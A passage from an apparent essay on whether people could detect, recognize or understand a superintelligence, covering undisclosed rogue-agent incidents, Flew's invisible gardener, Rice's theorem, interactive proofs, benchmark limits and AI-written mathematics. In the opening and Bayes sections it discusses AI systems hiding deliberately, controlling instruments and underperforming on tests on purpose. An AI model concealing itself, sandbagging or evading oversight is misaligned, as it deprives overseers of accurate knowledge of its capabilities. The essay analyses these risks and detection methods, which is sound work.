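$$100 \times \frac{6}{141{,}006} \approx 0.4\%$$

of coming across one of the six, and would have needed more than five months for an even chance. Anthropic's review found all three incidents by its second day. How quickly people discover something can therefore depend mostly on how hard they look, as long as the system leaves the records intact.

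Larger collections of incidents show similar delays. Forlini counts 19 incidents on OpenAI's disclosure page, most from May or June, that OpenAI did not discover or disclose until months later. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* describes a ledger, kept by the company Manifold Security, of 59 publicly reported incidents between July 2025 and September 2026. The median time from the first act to disclosure was 70 days, which is close to the 69 days in the 1% model only by coincidence. But disclosure can come long after discovery. In the Medicare case, OpenAI knew for at least 43 of the 97 days.

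All these figures leave out the slowest cases. Manifold's ledger was current on 30 October, so it could include an incident from 1 September only if somebody disclosed it within 59 days. It can't include an incident that nobody has discovered. The typical delay across all incidents must be longer than the typical delay in the ledger, but nobody knows by how much.

Biologists estimate how many animals they have missed by counting twice, and the same method can be applied to incidents. Suppose one team finds 20 incidents and another, working independently, finds 15, including 10 that the first team also found. The second team found half of the first team's incidents, so it probably finds about half of all incidents, and the total should be about 30. Together the teams found 25, so they both missed about five. The method fails if both teams miss the same incidents for the same reason. A system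 that hid on purpose would cause this, so the estimate would not include it.

### A claim that nothing could disprove

The philosopher Antony Flew told a story about two explorers who find a jungle clearing where flowers grow among the weeds. One of them says a gardener must look after it. They keep watch but see nobody, so he decides the gardener is invisible. They put up an electric fence and patrol with bloodhounds, but still detect nobody. He concludes that the gardener also has no scent, makes no sound and doesn't feel electric shocks. The other asks how such a gardener differs from an imaginary one, or from no gardener at all.

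Flew was writing about religious belief, but people can defend the belief in a hidden superintelligence in the same way. The believers in Vinge's joke about 2070 do this when they say, "It happened and you never noticed it!" The Kurzweil Library jokingly replied that the whole singularity movement might be a conspiracy to cover up a singularity that had already happened. On that theory, talk about a future singularity would be a sign that one had already happened.

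Some people who say that we missed the singularity mean something much more ordinary. In *The Singularity*, the science-fiction writer Terry Bisson uses the word for the move from a world of firelight and horses to one connected by electronics. Everybody saw that change, and the only question is whether to call it a singularity. The New Atlantis objects that if people can debate whether a singularity has happened, it cannot be the one that believers hope for: "The unrecognized eschaton is no eschaton at all." (The eschaton is the end of the world as religions foretell it.) That is a fair reply to anyone who expects a singularity to transform human life, but a superintelligence still preparing in secret would not have transformed anything yet.

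A silent sky does not favour quiet civilizations over none, and Bayes' rule gives the same result for a perfectly hidden superintelligence. Let $H$ be the claim that a superintelligence is hiding and $A$ the claim that there is none. Then

$$\frac{P(H \mid \text{no signs})}{P(A \mid \text{no signs})} = \frac{P(\text{no signs} \mid H)}{P(\text{no signs} \mid A)} \times \frac{P(H)}{P(A)}.$$

If the superintelligence hides perfectly, people are certain to see no signs under either claim, so the first fraction on the right is 1 and the odds don't change. Someone who began with odds of 1 to 1,000 that a superintelligence was hiding should still have those odds after a century without signs.

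The silence does count against a superintelligence that hides imperfectly. If people have a 1% chance of discovering it each day, a year without signs multiplies the odds that it exists by 0.0255, lowering them from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 39,000. But silence doesn't count against a superintelligence that controls the instruments, which is the kind of claim the explorer in Flew's story keeps retreating to, because people would see no signs whether it existed or not. In the mixed case, with a 10% chance that the system controls the instruments, a year of silence lowers the odds only to about 1 in 8,100, and no length of silence can lower them below 1 in 10,000.

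The starting odds that a superintelligence is hiding have to come from other evidence, such as whether anyone has the hardware and methods to build one. No computer in 1950 was nearly powerful enough to run one, so a person then could be much more confident that none was hiding than a person in 2026 can be.

The claim is also less like Flew's if the hiding is meant to end, because his gardener never shows himself. An AI that followed Bostrom's four phases would eventually act openly and prove that it had been there, though perhaps too late for anyone to use the information. A superintelligence that hid forever to avoid disturbing people would be much closer to the gardener. If it hid perfectly, the remaining humans could not tell from anything they saw whether it existed.

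## Whether people could tell that a mind is superintelligent

People could know where a superintelligence runs and who built it, yet fail to recognize that it is superintelligent. This could happen even if its makers could question it whenever they liked and it did its best on every task. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) write in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* that "we may not even know when superintelligent machines have arrived", because no general method can decide whether a machine is intelligent.

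Most of their paper is about whether people could contain such a machine. The claim about recognition takes up one short section and rests on a theorem from 1953, which builds on an older result about whether programs stop.

### The halting problem

Some programs finish and others run forever, and it can be very hard to tell which. For example, a program could check the even numbers from 4 upwards and stop if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. It would stop only if Goldbach's conjecture, which mathematicians have been trying to prove since 1742, is false.

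Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can predict, for every program and every input, whether the program will stop. Suppose someone had written such a predictor, called Halt. They could then write another program, Contrary, which takes the text of any program as its input and does the following:

1. It uses Halt to find out whether that program would stop if someone fed it its own text.
2. If the prediction is "stops", Contrary runs forever. If the prediction is "runs forever", Contrary stops.

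When Contrary is given its own text, it runs forever if Halt predicts that it will stop, and it stops if Halt predicts that it will run forever. Halt is wrong either way, so it cannot be right about every program.

### Rice's theorem

Henry Gordon Rice's theorem extended this result to any property that depends only on the answers a program gives, provided that some programs have the property and others lack it. No program can decide, in every case, whether a given program has such a property.

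To apply this to superintelligence, imagine a perfect tester, a program that reads any other program's code and reports whether that program is superintelligent. Suppose also that at least one superintelligent program exists, and call it S. Anyone who owned the tester could solve the halting problem. To find out whether a program P stops on an input x, they would write a new program, Q, that responds to every question in two steps:

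1. Run P on x and ignore the result.
2. If P stops, answer the question exactly as S would.

If P stops on x, Q gives the same answers as S, so it is superintelligent. If P runs forever, Q never reaches the second step and gives no answers, so it is not superintelligent. The owner can therefore learn whether P stops by giving Q's code to the tester, without anyone running Q. Since no program can determine this in every case, the perfect tester cannot exist.

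Alfonseca and colleagues work through this kind of argument about harm. Their version of Q runs P on x and then harms people, so a perfect test for harmfulness would also solve the halting problem. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024) applies a similar construction to the question of whether a judge would accept an AI's output. For intelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues only cite Rice's theorem.

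They also state the theorem too broadly, as if it covered every property that some programs have and others lack. It covers only properties of what a program does, not of how it is built. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) gives a counterexample to the broad version, which is that anyone can check whether a machine has at most 100 internal states by reading its description.

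### Whether speed is part of intelligence

Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, argues that Rice's theorem probably doesn't cover intelligence. Program Q helps to show why. If P took a trillion years to stop, Q would take that long to answer its first question. Its answers would still match those of S, so a definition based only on answers would count Q as superintelligent.

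Fox, a physicist, imagines a version of ChatGPT that takes a year to reply to each query. He suggests that people would think it less intelligent, no matter how good its replies were. He is more confident that speed matters for superintelligence, because a superintelligence has to outperform people at everything, including very fast games of chess.

If intelligence depends partly on speed, two programs that always give the same answers can differ in intelligence, so Rice's theorem does not apply. Fox therefore considers Alfonseca and colleagues' conclusion mistaken. He claims only that nobody has ruled out a perfect tester. One could still be impossible, since some properties that depend on how a program works are also undecidable.

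A small change to Q makes the argument work even with a time limit. The new version responds to a question of $n$ characters by first running P on x for only $n$ steps. If P has stopped by then, it gives a silly answer, and otherwise it answers as S would. It is never much slower than S. If P runs forever, it always answers as S does. If P stops after $k$ steps, it gives silly answers to every question of $k$ characters or more. So a perfect tester is still impossible if a superintelligence has to answer questions of every length well and the time limit leaves room for the extra steps.

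In practice, nobody needs good answers to infinitely long lists of questions. Suppose people only care about questions of up to 1,000 characters and allow an hour for each. Then a perfect procedure exists, given some way to mark the answers: put every possible question to the machine and stop it after an hour each time. But with an alphabet of 30 characters, there are about

$$30^{1000} \approx 10^{1477}$$

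questions, so nobody could ever carry it out. Gumbau Mezquita finds something similar for safety, where checking a single finite system is possible in principle but can take an impractical amount of computing.

*The Relativity of AGI* (Majumdar, 2026) also uses Rice's theorem. It argues that no program can certify artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means a machine about as capable as a person at most mental tasks. But the paper's definition of AGI limits how much time and computing a system may use. A program that waits for P to stop could exceed any limit, so Fox's objection applies here too.

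### Judging one machine

Even where Rice's theorem applies, it rules out only a procedure that is right about every possible program. No program can decide, for every program, whether it plays good chess, but people know that Stockfish plays better than any human because they have watched it win.

Alfonseca and colleagues used the example of busy beavers, which has since become a good illustration of this. A busy beaver is a very simple computer that writes as many symbols on a blank tape as any machine with the same number of internal states can before stopping. No procedure can identify the busy beavers of every size. When the paper appeared, there were still about 40 five-state machines that people believed would run forever, but they could not prove it. In 2024 the Busy Beaver Challenge, an online group with many amateur members, finished working out which of the nearly 17 trillion five-state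 machines eventually stop. They confirmed that the five-state busy beaver is a machine two researchers found in 1989, which writes 4,098 symbols in 47,176,870 steps. People settled trillions of individual cases even though the general problem is undecidable.

Alfonseca and colleagues accept that approximate methods can work, with "an arbitrarily small, yet positive, error rate". They are discussing how to tell whether a machine is harmful, where a single mistake could be a catastrophe. A small error rate is much more acceptable when people only want to recognize a superintelligence. Employers make far larger errors when they judge people's ability, and they can revise their judgments as they see more of someone's work.

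The theorem applies to every tester that is a program, however intelligent, so a superintelligence could not write a perfect tester either. The theorem therefore does not depend on the gap between human and superhuman minds.

Fox quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who points out that people decide what machines to build and don't have to control one that arrived from outer space. Fox worries that people understand current AI systems so poorly that the systems might as well have come from outer space. This poor understanding is a good reason to judge the systems by their results.

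### Checking an answer that nobody could find

People may be able to judge a machine's results without being as able as the machine, because checking an answer is often much easier than finding it. Most people can multiply 83 by 97 on paper in a minute, but finding two smaller whole numbers that multiply to give 8,051 takes much longer. The difference grows rapidly with the size of the number.

Nobody is known to have factored RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that a security company published as a challenge. If a machine produced the number's two prime factors, anyone could check them by long multiplication. Each factor has about 309 digits, so the check would take about 95,000 single-digit multiplications, which is perhaps two weeks of work by hand or an instant on a phone. People can also make new problems of this kind by multiplying two large primes and keeping the primes secret. They can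 therefore test a machine on problems that none of them could solve from the product alone, and still check its answers with certainty.

Success would show only that the machine could do one thing that no person can. A large enough quantum computer could also factor such numbers without being intelligent.

Mathematical proofs cover a much wider range of problems. In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, many with proofs in Lean, a language in which an ordinary program can check each step. People still have to confirm that the Lean statement matches the manuscript's claim, but that is usually much easier than finding the proof. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026), OpenAI cautioned that the results without formal proofs could contain errors. People can also check a proof without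 understanding it.

Some claims have no known short proof, but a weak checker can still test many of them by asking random questions. Suppose a colour-blind man has a red ball and a green ball that look the same to him, and a friend tells him that they are different. He holds them behind his back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, and shows them again. If his friend can see a difference, she will always know whether he swapped them. If she is bluffing, she will be right half the time, and her chance of being right 20 times in a row is about one in a million. After 20 correct answers, the man can be nearly certain that the balls differ and that his friend can see a difference he can't.

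Computer scientists call this an interactive proof. The friend is the "prover" and the man is the "verifier". A method called the sum-check protocol shows how much stronger than the verifier the prover can be. The prover claims to know the total of a formula over every combination of 0s and 1s. Take

$$g(x,y) = 2xy + x + 3.$$

The four combinations give 3, 3, 4 and 6, so the total is 16. Both sides keep only the remainder after dividing by a prime, here 101. The verifier checks the total without adding up the four values:

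1. The prover adds up the formula over $y$ but leaves $x$ unknown, which gives the line $4x + 6$. The verifier checks that its values at 0 and 1, which are 6 and 10, add up to 16.
2. The verifier picks a random $x$, say 5, where the line has the value 26. The prover puts 5 into the formula, which gives $10y + 8$. The verifier checks that its values at 0 and 1, which are 8 and 18, add up to 26.
3. The verifier picks a random $y$, say 7, and works out $g(5,7)$ directly. It is 78, which matches $10 \times 7 + 8$.

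A prover who claimed that the total was 17 would have to send a false line in step 1, because the true line gives 16. Two different lines agree at no more than one point, so for at least 100 of the 101 values of $x$ that the verifier might pick, the prover would have to defend another false value in step 2. The same applies to $y$, so the verifier would accept the false total with a probability of at most 2 in 101.

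With two unknowns this saves no work. With 100 unknowns there are $2^{100}$, or about $1.3 \times 10^{30}$, values to add up, but the verifier needs only about 100 short rounds. If the prime is around $10^{18}$ and the formula contains no powers of the unknowns, the verifier would miss a lie with a probability of about $10^{-16}$.

In 1990 the computer scientist Adi Shamir, building on other people's work, proved that a verifier with modest computing time can check any claim that a prover could settle with modest memory and unlimited time. This includes claims about who can force a win in many board games, provided the games can't run too long. The verifier would not need to follow the winning strategy, but for a large board the prover might need more computing than the universe could supply.

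### Abilities that are hard to check

These methods work for questions with definite answers that somebody can check. Long-range strategy is harder to judge because the results arrive late and depend on luck. Suppose an AI's ten-year plans succeed 60% of the time, and the best human strategist's succeed 50% of the time. It would take about 150 plans to tell the difference reliably. A hundred and fifty companies could each try one, but they would have to wait ten years, and a single recession could ruin most of the plans at once. A bigger advantage would take far fewer plans to detect, about eight if the AI's plans succeeded 90% of the time.

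Even waiting does not help people assess a system's moral judgement, because they have no agreed set of right answers. Fox notes that it is unclear even what should count as harming someone. A system would sometimes disagree with us whether its moral judgement was better or worse than ours. People could check whether its views were consistent and its facts correct, and they might find its arguments convincing, but a very persuasive system could convince them even if it was wrong.

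Bostrom's definition requires superiority in virtually all domains, so people could confirm a mind's superiority in only some of them and would have to infer it in the rest. This kind of inference works fairly well for humans, since people who are good at one mental task tend to be good at others. It is riskier for AI, whose abilities can be far more uneven.

### Where the tests run out

Researchers already have trouble measuring systems that nobody has shown to be superintelligent. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR (2026) called measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. It estimated that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon of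 "at least 16 hours".

A simple model shows how quickly such estimates become vague. Suppose an AI passes 18 out of 20 tasks that take people 16 hours each. Its true success rate $p$ on tasks of that length could easily be anywhere from 70% to 97%. If its odds of success halve whenever the tasks get twice as long, its time horizon is

$$16 \times \frac{p}{1-p} \text{ hours},$$

which is anywhere from about 37 to about 520 hours. The test shows that the AI is beyond 16 hours but says very little about how far. It may also show less than the AI can do, if the AI is underperforming on purpose.

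Results can also depend heavily on how people run the test. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of interactive puzzles from the ARC Prize Foundation, all of which people can solve. In spring 2026 the best AI score was about 0.5%. In September the ARC Prize Foundation (2026) reported two same-day scores for GPT-6 Astra in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The model scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard software around it and 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's working memory.

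OpenAI said that Astra "saturates" the test. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* (2026) credits the surrounding software for the higher score. The foundation treats 62.7% as the figure to compare with other models, and says it is not claiming that Astra is AGI.

Part of this dispute is about what is being tested, since a person can also do things with a notebook that they could not do without one. But even an undisputed 100% would not show that Astra was superhuman. People can solve every puzzle, so a perfect score is compatible with any ability at or above the human level.

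Harder tests also become too easy. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of very difficult mathematics problems from Epoch AI. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that the best score was about 5% in July 2025, and that Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026 and then solved the last problem that no AI had solved. Epoch declared the tier saturated. Epoch had already corrected errors affecting 42% of all FrontierMath problems. As AI systems overtake the people who write the tests, an answer marked wrong is increasingly likely to be due to a mistake in the answer key.

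A test can also miss rare failures. Majumdar considers two worlds that are identical except that one contains a small fraction of tasks that the system fails. If the system fails one task in 1,000, a test of 500 randomly chosen tasks will include none of these failures about 61% of the time. So a perfect score on a finite test cannot establish that a system has no serious gaps.

People can extend a scale of ability beyond their own level by comparing machines with each other. Suppose the best human chess player scores one point for every nine that engine A scores, A does equally badly against engine B, and B does equally badly against engine C. Under the standard rating formula these odds multiply, so the human should score about one point for every 729 that C scores. People would then know how far ahead C was, even though none of them could compete with it. But this method requires somebody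 to decide who won, which is easy in chess and hard in statesmanship.

Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, a report from Google DeepMind, base their account of superintelligence on an exact measure of general intelligence, the Legg–Hutter score. It is an average over every task that a computer could simulate:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V^{\pi}_{\mu}.$$

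Here $V^{\pi}_{\mu}$ is how well the system $\pi$ does on task $\mu$, and $K(\mu)$ is the length of the shortest program that describes the task, so simple tasks count for more. Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because there are infinitely many tasks and no program can work out $K$ for all of them. But the score puts intelligence on a continuous scale. If that is right, there may be no particular day on which superintelligence arrives, so people might not know when it had arrived. This reason does not depend on Rice's theorem.

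Genewein and colleagues' practical standard for a superintelligence is that it should outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on one problem using 2010 technology, and should take perhaps a tenth of the time. Paying 20,000 experts $100,000 a year each for those ten years would cost $20 billion for a single problem.

They also mention a different definition, on which a system is superintelligent if it does virtually as well alone as it does with the help of a large group of people. They prefer not to use it, partly because readers might conclude that people had become obsolete. But this definition would be much easier to test. Testers could add some people to the system's projects and see whether the results improved, without having to assemble a rival team of experts.

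### Firms and markets as superintelligences

Damien Sullivan's claim that companies already are superhuman intelligences illustrates how much recognizing a superintelligence depends on how it is defined. In the 1998 posts by Finney and colleagues, he describes the market as an ocean of minds that exchange thoughts and desires through language, writing and prices. Large structures form in it for particular projects, such as sending people to the Moon, and break up when the work is done. This closely resembles the shifting superhuman minds that Vinge imagined. Sullivan concludes that, as far as superhuman beings and achievements go, "the Singularity happened already", or we are in the middle of it.

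He concedes that a firm's consciousness is no more than human and that a stupid chief executive or bad data can lead it into stupid mistakes. He doubts that minds with direct neural links would be immune to such mistakes.

Whether Sullivan is right depends on what a company has to beat. Boeing is far better than any individual at building airliners, but Bostrom's definition requires breadth, and groups are not better than individuals at everything. In 1999 Kasparov won a chess game against more than 50,000 people, who voted on each of their moves. A company could hire Kasparov, but it would then play only as well as he does. The definition that Genewein and colleagues use excludes ordinary companies, because it requires a superintelligence to outperform groups of about the same size.

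The same disagreement over definitions could arise about an AI that was only somewhat better than people. Definitions would matter much less for a system that could design a better airliner than Boeing's in a week, beat every chess player and do as well at nearly everything else, because it would meet both Bostrom's definition and the stricter one.

Some people might still refuse to call the system intelligent. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026), an essay defending the view that AGI is impossible, questions whether rising benchmark scores are evidence of general intelligence. Someone who held that view could accept that the airliner flew and still describe its designer as a collection of narrow skills. They would disagree about what to call the system but would have no reason to expect it to fail.

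## Whether people could understand what they observed

Someone who watched a machine design a better airliner than Boeing's could see that the airliner flew without understanding why the design worked. The physicist David Deutsch thinks that people could always find out. He calls people "universal explainers", meaning that with enough time, memory and tools they can understand anything that has an explanation. If he is right, a superintelligence could be far ahead of people but could have no explanation that they were incapable of understanding. Other writers suspect that evolution left people unable to form certain concepts, and a superintelligence might think with those concepts.

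### The argument from universal computers

In Patel's *David Deutsch*, a podcast interview, Deutsch splits his case into a half about the brain's hardware and a half about the software it runs. The hardware half compares the brain to a universal computer:

1. A few elementary operations are enough for any computation. One of them, NAND, takes two bits and returns 0 only if both are 1. Combinations of NAND can do everything in logic. To reverse a bit, for example, a machine applies NAND to two copies of it.
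2. A computer with such a set of operations and enough memory can imitate any other computer. It stores a description of the other machine and works out, one step at a time, what that machine would do next. Phones run games written for 1980s consoles in this way.
3. The brain is a universal computer too. A person with a pencil and enough paper can follow any program step by step.
4. All thinking is computation, so some program produces whatever a superintelligence thinks.
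5. Given enough memory and time, a human brain could therefore run that program and have the same thought.

Deutsch writes in *Beyond Reward and Punishment* that human brains "can think anything that AGIs can", limited only by speed and memory, both of which technology can equalize. He is responding to the fear that people would be to AGIs as insects are to people.

Suppose a human-like mind takes $10^{16}$ steps a second, as in the earlier calculations about heat. Someone working through one step a second on paper would need about 320 million years to reproduce one second of its thinking.

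A person who carried out a superintelligence's program by hand might not understand the thought it produced. The philosopher John Searle imagined a similar case, in which a man who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook. His answers are perfect, but he has no idea what they mean.

Deutsch means instead that the brain itself would run the program, but nobody can load a program into a brain. He told Patel that an ape could probably have a fully human intellect if somebody made intricate changes to its neurons. By that standard, ape hardware can handle quantum theory, yet no ape has learned any. So the hardware half of the argument establishes very little about what a mind can come to understand without such changes, and the rest of the argument depends on the software.

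### Whether explaining is all or nothing

Following the philosopher Karl Popper, Deutsch thinks that people create knowledge by guessing explanations and then criticizing the guesses. He argues that every thinking being, biological or artificial, must create knowledge in fundamentally the same way. If so, people could retrace how a superintelligence reached its ideas. He also concludes that ordinary human concepts, such as creativity, disobedience and morality, would apply to such a mind. That would help people understand its aims as well as its discoveries.

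David Deutsch's book *The Beginning of Infinity* describes how a small change can make a limited system universal. A writing system with one picture per word can record only the words that have pictures. An alphabet can record every word in the language, including words that nobody has coined yet. He thinks human thought made a jump of this kind, after which no explanation was out of reach. But an alphabet is universal only for words, so it can't record a melody. People may likewise be able to produce every explanation of a certain kind but miss other kinds.

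Patel pressed Deutsch on whether the ability to explain comes in degrees. More than a fifth of American adults score at the lowest level on a literacy survey, where people may be unable to find the expiry date on a driving licence. Patel asked whether they could learn quantum computing. Deutsch said they could, except for people with serious brain defects. He attributed the difficulty to culture and existing ideas, and compared it to that of a man who would like to speak Mandarin but will never want to enough to learn it.

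This answer is hard to test. If someone studies a subject for years and fails to understand it, Deutsch can always say that they lacked the right background or enough motivation. The failure would look the same if they had reached a real limit on what they could understand.

### Concepts that a mind might lack

The philosopher Colin McGinn stated the opposite view precisely in 1989. He called a type of mind "cognitively closed" to a property if its ways of forming concepts cannot lead it to understand that property. The property is still real, and a different type of mind might understand it easily.

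McGinn's main example is consciousness. He thinks some ordinary natural property of the brain explains it, but that people cannot form a concept of that property. People learn about their experiences through introspection and about the brain through the senses, and neither method reveals both.

Thomas Nagel, another philosopher, makes the point with people instead of animals. He argues that someone with a permanent mental age of nine could never understand general relativity. If everybody were like that, relativity would still be true, but nobody would be able to think of it. He sees no reason to assume that actual adults are free of such limits.

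The astronomer Martin Rees makes a similar comparison with chimpanzees, which cannot understand quantum theory. Scientific American's *Is David Deutsch's Vision of Endless Understanding Delusional?* agrees with Rees, arguing that natural selection designed people to reproduce, not to understand black holes. It adds that most physicists accept quantum mechanics because its predictions work, even though it doesn't make sense to them. Deutsch thinks it makes perfect sense if there are many parallel universes, but few other physicists find that explanation as compelling.

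Evolution limits what people can picture. Nobody can visualize a four-dimensional cube, but a schoolchild can work out some of its properties. A square has 4 corners and a cube has 8, so the four-dimensional version has 16. If the sides are 1 unit long, the longest diagonal is $\sqrt{2}$ in a square, $\sqrt{3}$ in a cube and $\sqrt{4}$, or 2, in four dimensions. Mathematicians have used such spaces for well over a century. So people can sometimes reason about things they can't picture, though other limits may affect reasoning itself.

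Deutsch's strongest reply is that believing in limits on what people can explain is a return to superstition. If a part of reality affects people but no explanation of it is possible, he argues, they can say nothing about it that is better than a story about gods. But a limit on human explanations is much more modest than a limit on all explanations. Lightning has a natural explanation even though chimpanzees cannot explain it.

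People who lacked a concept might not notice. Chimpanzees aren't puzzled by quantum theory, because they can't ask about it. People born blind do know that colour exists, because sighted people agree about which apples are red and can show this by sorting them. If all of humanity lacked a concept, nobody could provide that kind of evidence until a superintelligence arrived. If it made predictions that people could check, then tried and failed to make them understand how it had done so, that would be the best evidence yet of cognitive closure.

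If people failed for a long time to understand what a superintelligence was doing, that would not prove that they never could. Mathematicians tried for more than 350 years to prove Fermat's last theorem before Andrew Wiles succeeded.

### When there is simply too much to understand

A mind can fall short without lacking any concept. Suppose a mathematician works 1,800 hours a year for 40 years and reads a page every ten minutes. In a whole career she can read

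$$\frac{40 \times 1{,}800 \times 60}{10} = 432{,}000 \text{ pages}.$$

A person couldn't follow a million-page argument, even if every page were easy, or understand an idea that required mastering all those pages first. Her limits on how much she can take in would therefore also limit which ideas she can understand. Deutsch accepts that people have limits of speed and memory, so he and his critics disagree mainly about whether those limits are permanent.

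Some proofs are already too long for a person to read. In 2016, three computer scientists used a computer to settle whether all the whole numbers from 1 to 7,825 could be coloured red or blue so that no three numbers with $a^2 + b^2 = c^2$, such as 3, 4 and 5, were all the same colour. The computer proved that this is impossible, and the proof took up about 200 terabytes. At 1,000 characters a minute, reading it without a break would take about 380,000 years.

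Yet people understand how the computer reached its answer. It worked through a vast number of cases. There may be no deeper reason for the answer, or there may be a short one that nobody has found. How much the remaining humans could understand depends partly on how often a superintelligence's long arguments have short explanations, which nobody knows in advance.

Large groups can also divide an argument among their members. The original proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a famous theorem in algebra, fills more than 10,000 pages, written by about a hundred mathematicians. Few people, if any, have read all of it, but specialists have understood the parts. Whether humanity then understands the theorem depends partly on what counts as understanding.

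Deutsch answers that people can extend their minds, as they already do with writing. He told Patel that if somebody builds a computer that thinks faster than the brain, people can use the same technology to think just as fast. Patel doubted that anyone could expand a brain's memory and speed so easily.

Like Vinge's idea of intelligence amplification, a device that helps people understand a superintelligence may not help the remaining humans even if it works, because its users may no longer count as remaining humans. A woman with a notebook or a phone still counts as one, but not if she replaces most of her memory and runs her thoughts a thousand times faster. A rough test for cases in between is to take the device away and ask her to use the idea on a new problem. If she can, the device taught her something; otherwise, the understanding belonged to her and the device together.

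An extended person who came back to explain things to those who had stayed as they were would face the same difficulty as a superintelligence that wanted to teach them. An adult can remember being five and still be unable to explain calculus to a five-year-old. Deutsch could fairly answer that if extension were available to everybody, people who refused it would be choosing not to understand, like the man who doesn't learn Mandarin. His claim would then be about what people could become, and it could be true even if the people who remain understand very little.

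### What grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

The chess study by Schut and colleagues is one of the few experiments on whether people can learn concepts found only in a machine. The study used AlphaZero, which suits the question well because it was trained without human games.

The team looked for concepts in positions where AlphaZero evaluated several plans. They compared its activations along the line of play it chose with those along lines it rejected, and searched for directions in the activations that separated the two, treating each one as a candidate concept.

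They then kept only the concepts that could be taught and were new to people. To test whether a concept could be taught, they trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated it and checked whether that version then did better on new positions of the same kind. To test whether the concept was new to people, they checked whether patterns from AlphaZero's games could reproduce it better than patterns from human games could.

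The grandmasters solved one round of puzzles before seeing AlphaZero's solutions and another afterwards, and all four found more of its moves in the final round. With only four players, chance could have produced this. If the solutions had taught them nothing and each player was equally likely to do better or worse, all four would have improved one time in 16. There was also no comparison group that practised without the solutions. Finding the right move doesn't necessarily mean understanding it, since a player can pick up a habit, such as giving up material for long-term pressure, without knowing when it works.

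The method also makes the result look more favourable to Deutsch than it is, because the grandmasters saw only ideas simple enough to correspond to a single direction in the activations. The study is still good evidence that people can understand some of what a superhuman machine knows.

### What mathematicians made of the 722 manuscripts

OpenAI's release of 722 manuscripts in October 2026 tested human understanding on a much larger scale, though nobody designed it as an experiment. The manuscripts form 372 families of related results. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says the average result took roughly as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, the company's most powerful service for the public.

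Reading them takes longer. Assume that each manuscript has 30 pages and that a reader spends ten minutes on a page. The total is

$$\frac{722 \times 30 \times 10}{60} = 3{,}610 \text{ hours},$$

or about two working years, even if every page is intelligible. The model's computing comes to about 1,100 hours at three hours for each of the 372 families. Ten minutes is also optimistic for a page of new mathematics. At two hours a page, one reader would need 24 years, although 200 specialists could divide the work and finish in about six weeks.

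Checking went faster than reading because computers did much of it. About 42% of the main results came with proofs in Lean. On 7 October, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts after someone found a sign error, and it revised 14 others, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs*. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, call repairs on that scale normal for new mathematics. Four days after the release, they also noted that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expected most of the results to be correct or fixable. He also expected some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones, and he was concerned about the majority, which nobody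 had yet verified in Lean.

People understood much less than they could observe. One manuscript proves the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimization problems even good approximate answers are hard to find. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) wrote the next day, in *The Mathocalypse*, that the proof had a Lean certificate but that apparently no human had understood "just about *any*" of the release. His wife, Dana Moshkovitz, who had spent much of her career on the conjecture, told him that the paper seemed like the work of someone on psychedelics. She called the new and bizarre recursive code it relies on "alien craziness" and said that nobody could read the paper without AI help.

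Some of this difficulty comes from bad writing rather than the limits of the human mind. Moshkovitz complained that the paper cited irrelevant work and used earlier results without justification, and she suspected that a more natural proof might exist. In an article republished by Superinteressante's *Matematicalipse*, the mathematician Melissa Lee describes a senior colleague who found one of his favourite problems in the release and tried to read the solution. He said that if he had received it as a journal editor, it would have gone straight in the bin. Human authors also write unreadable papers, and rewriting often fixes them.

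Other mathematicians recognized methods in the model's solutions. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Roman Sauer reports finding his favourite technique, replacing one geometric object with another from a different field, in the solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart". He was stunned, but he could tell what the model had done. Xie's *What the Machine Invented* (2026) extracts reusable lemmas, constructions and methods from 38 of the 372 families, without certifying that the proofs are right. A reader can therefore learn from an argument before anyone understands all of it.

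People can also use a result whose proof they don't understand. The number theorist Dongryul Kim said the release's proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture had spared him technical difficulties in his own work. He doubted anybody understood the proof even in late November, according to 72news.ru's *FT* (2026), which relays a Financial Times article.

Later proofs widened the gap between checking a result and understanding it. On 26 October OpenAI announced a 1,147-page proof that the equations of Yang–Mills theory, which are used throughout particle physics, have a sound mathematical basis. Five physicists confirmed that the Lean version corresponded to the problem and accepted the result two weeks later. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* quotes them as saying "we do not claim to fully understand" the written proof. They did have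 some understanding of it, because it extends a programme that the mathematical physicist Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s.

In November the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, which Vinge had imagined finding as easy as balancing a cheque book. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* describes the proof as 17 million lines of Lean with no accompanying paper. Independent mathematicians ran it through several proof-checkers the next day and found every step valid. At ten seconds a line, a person would need about 26 working years to read it.

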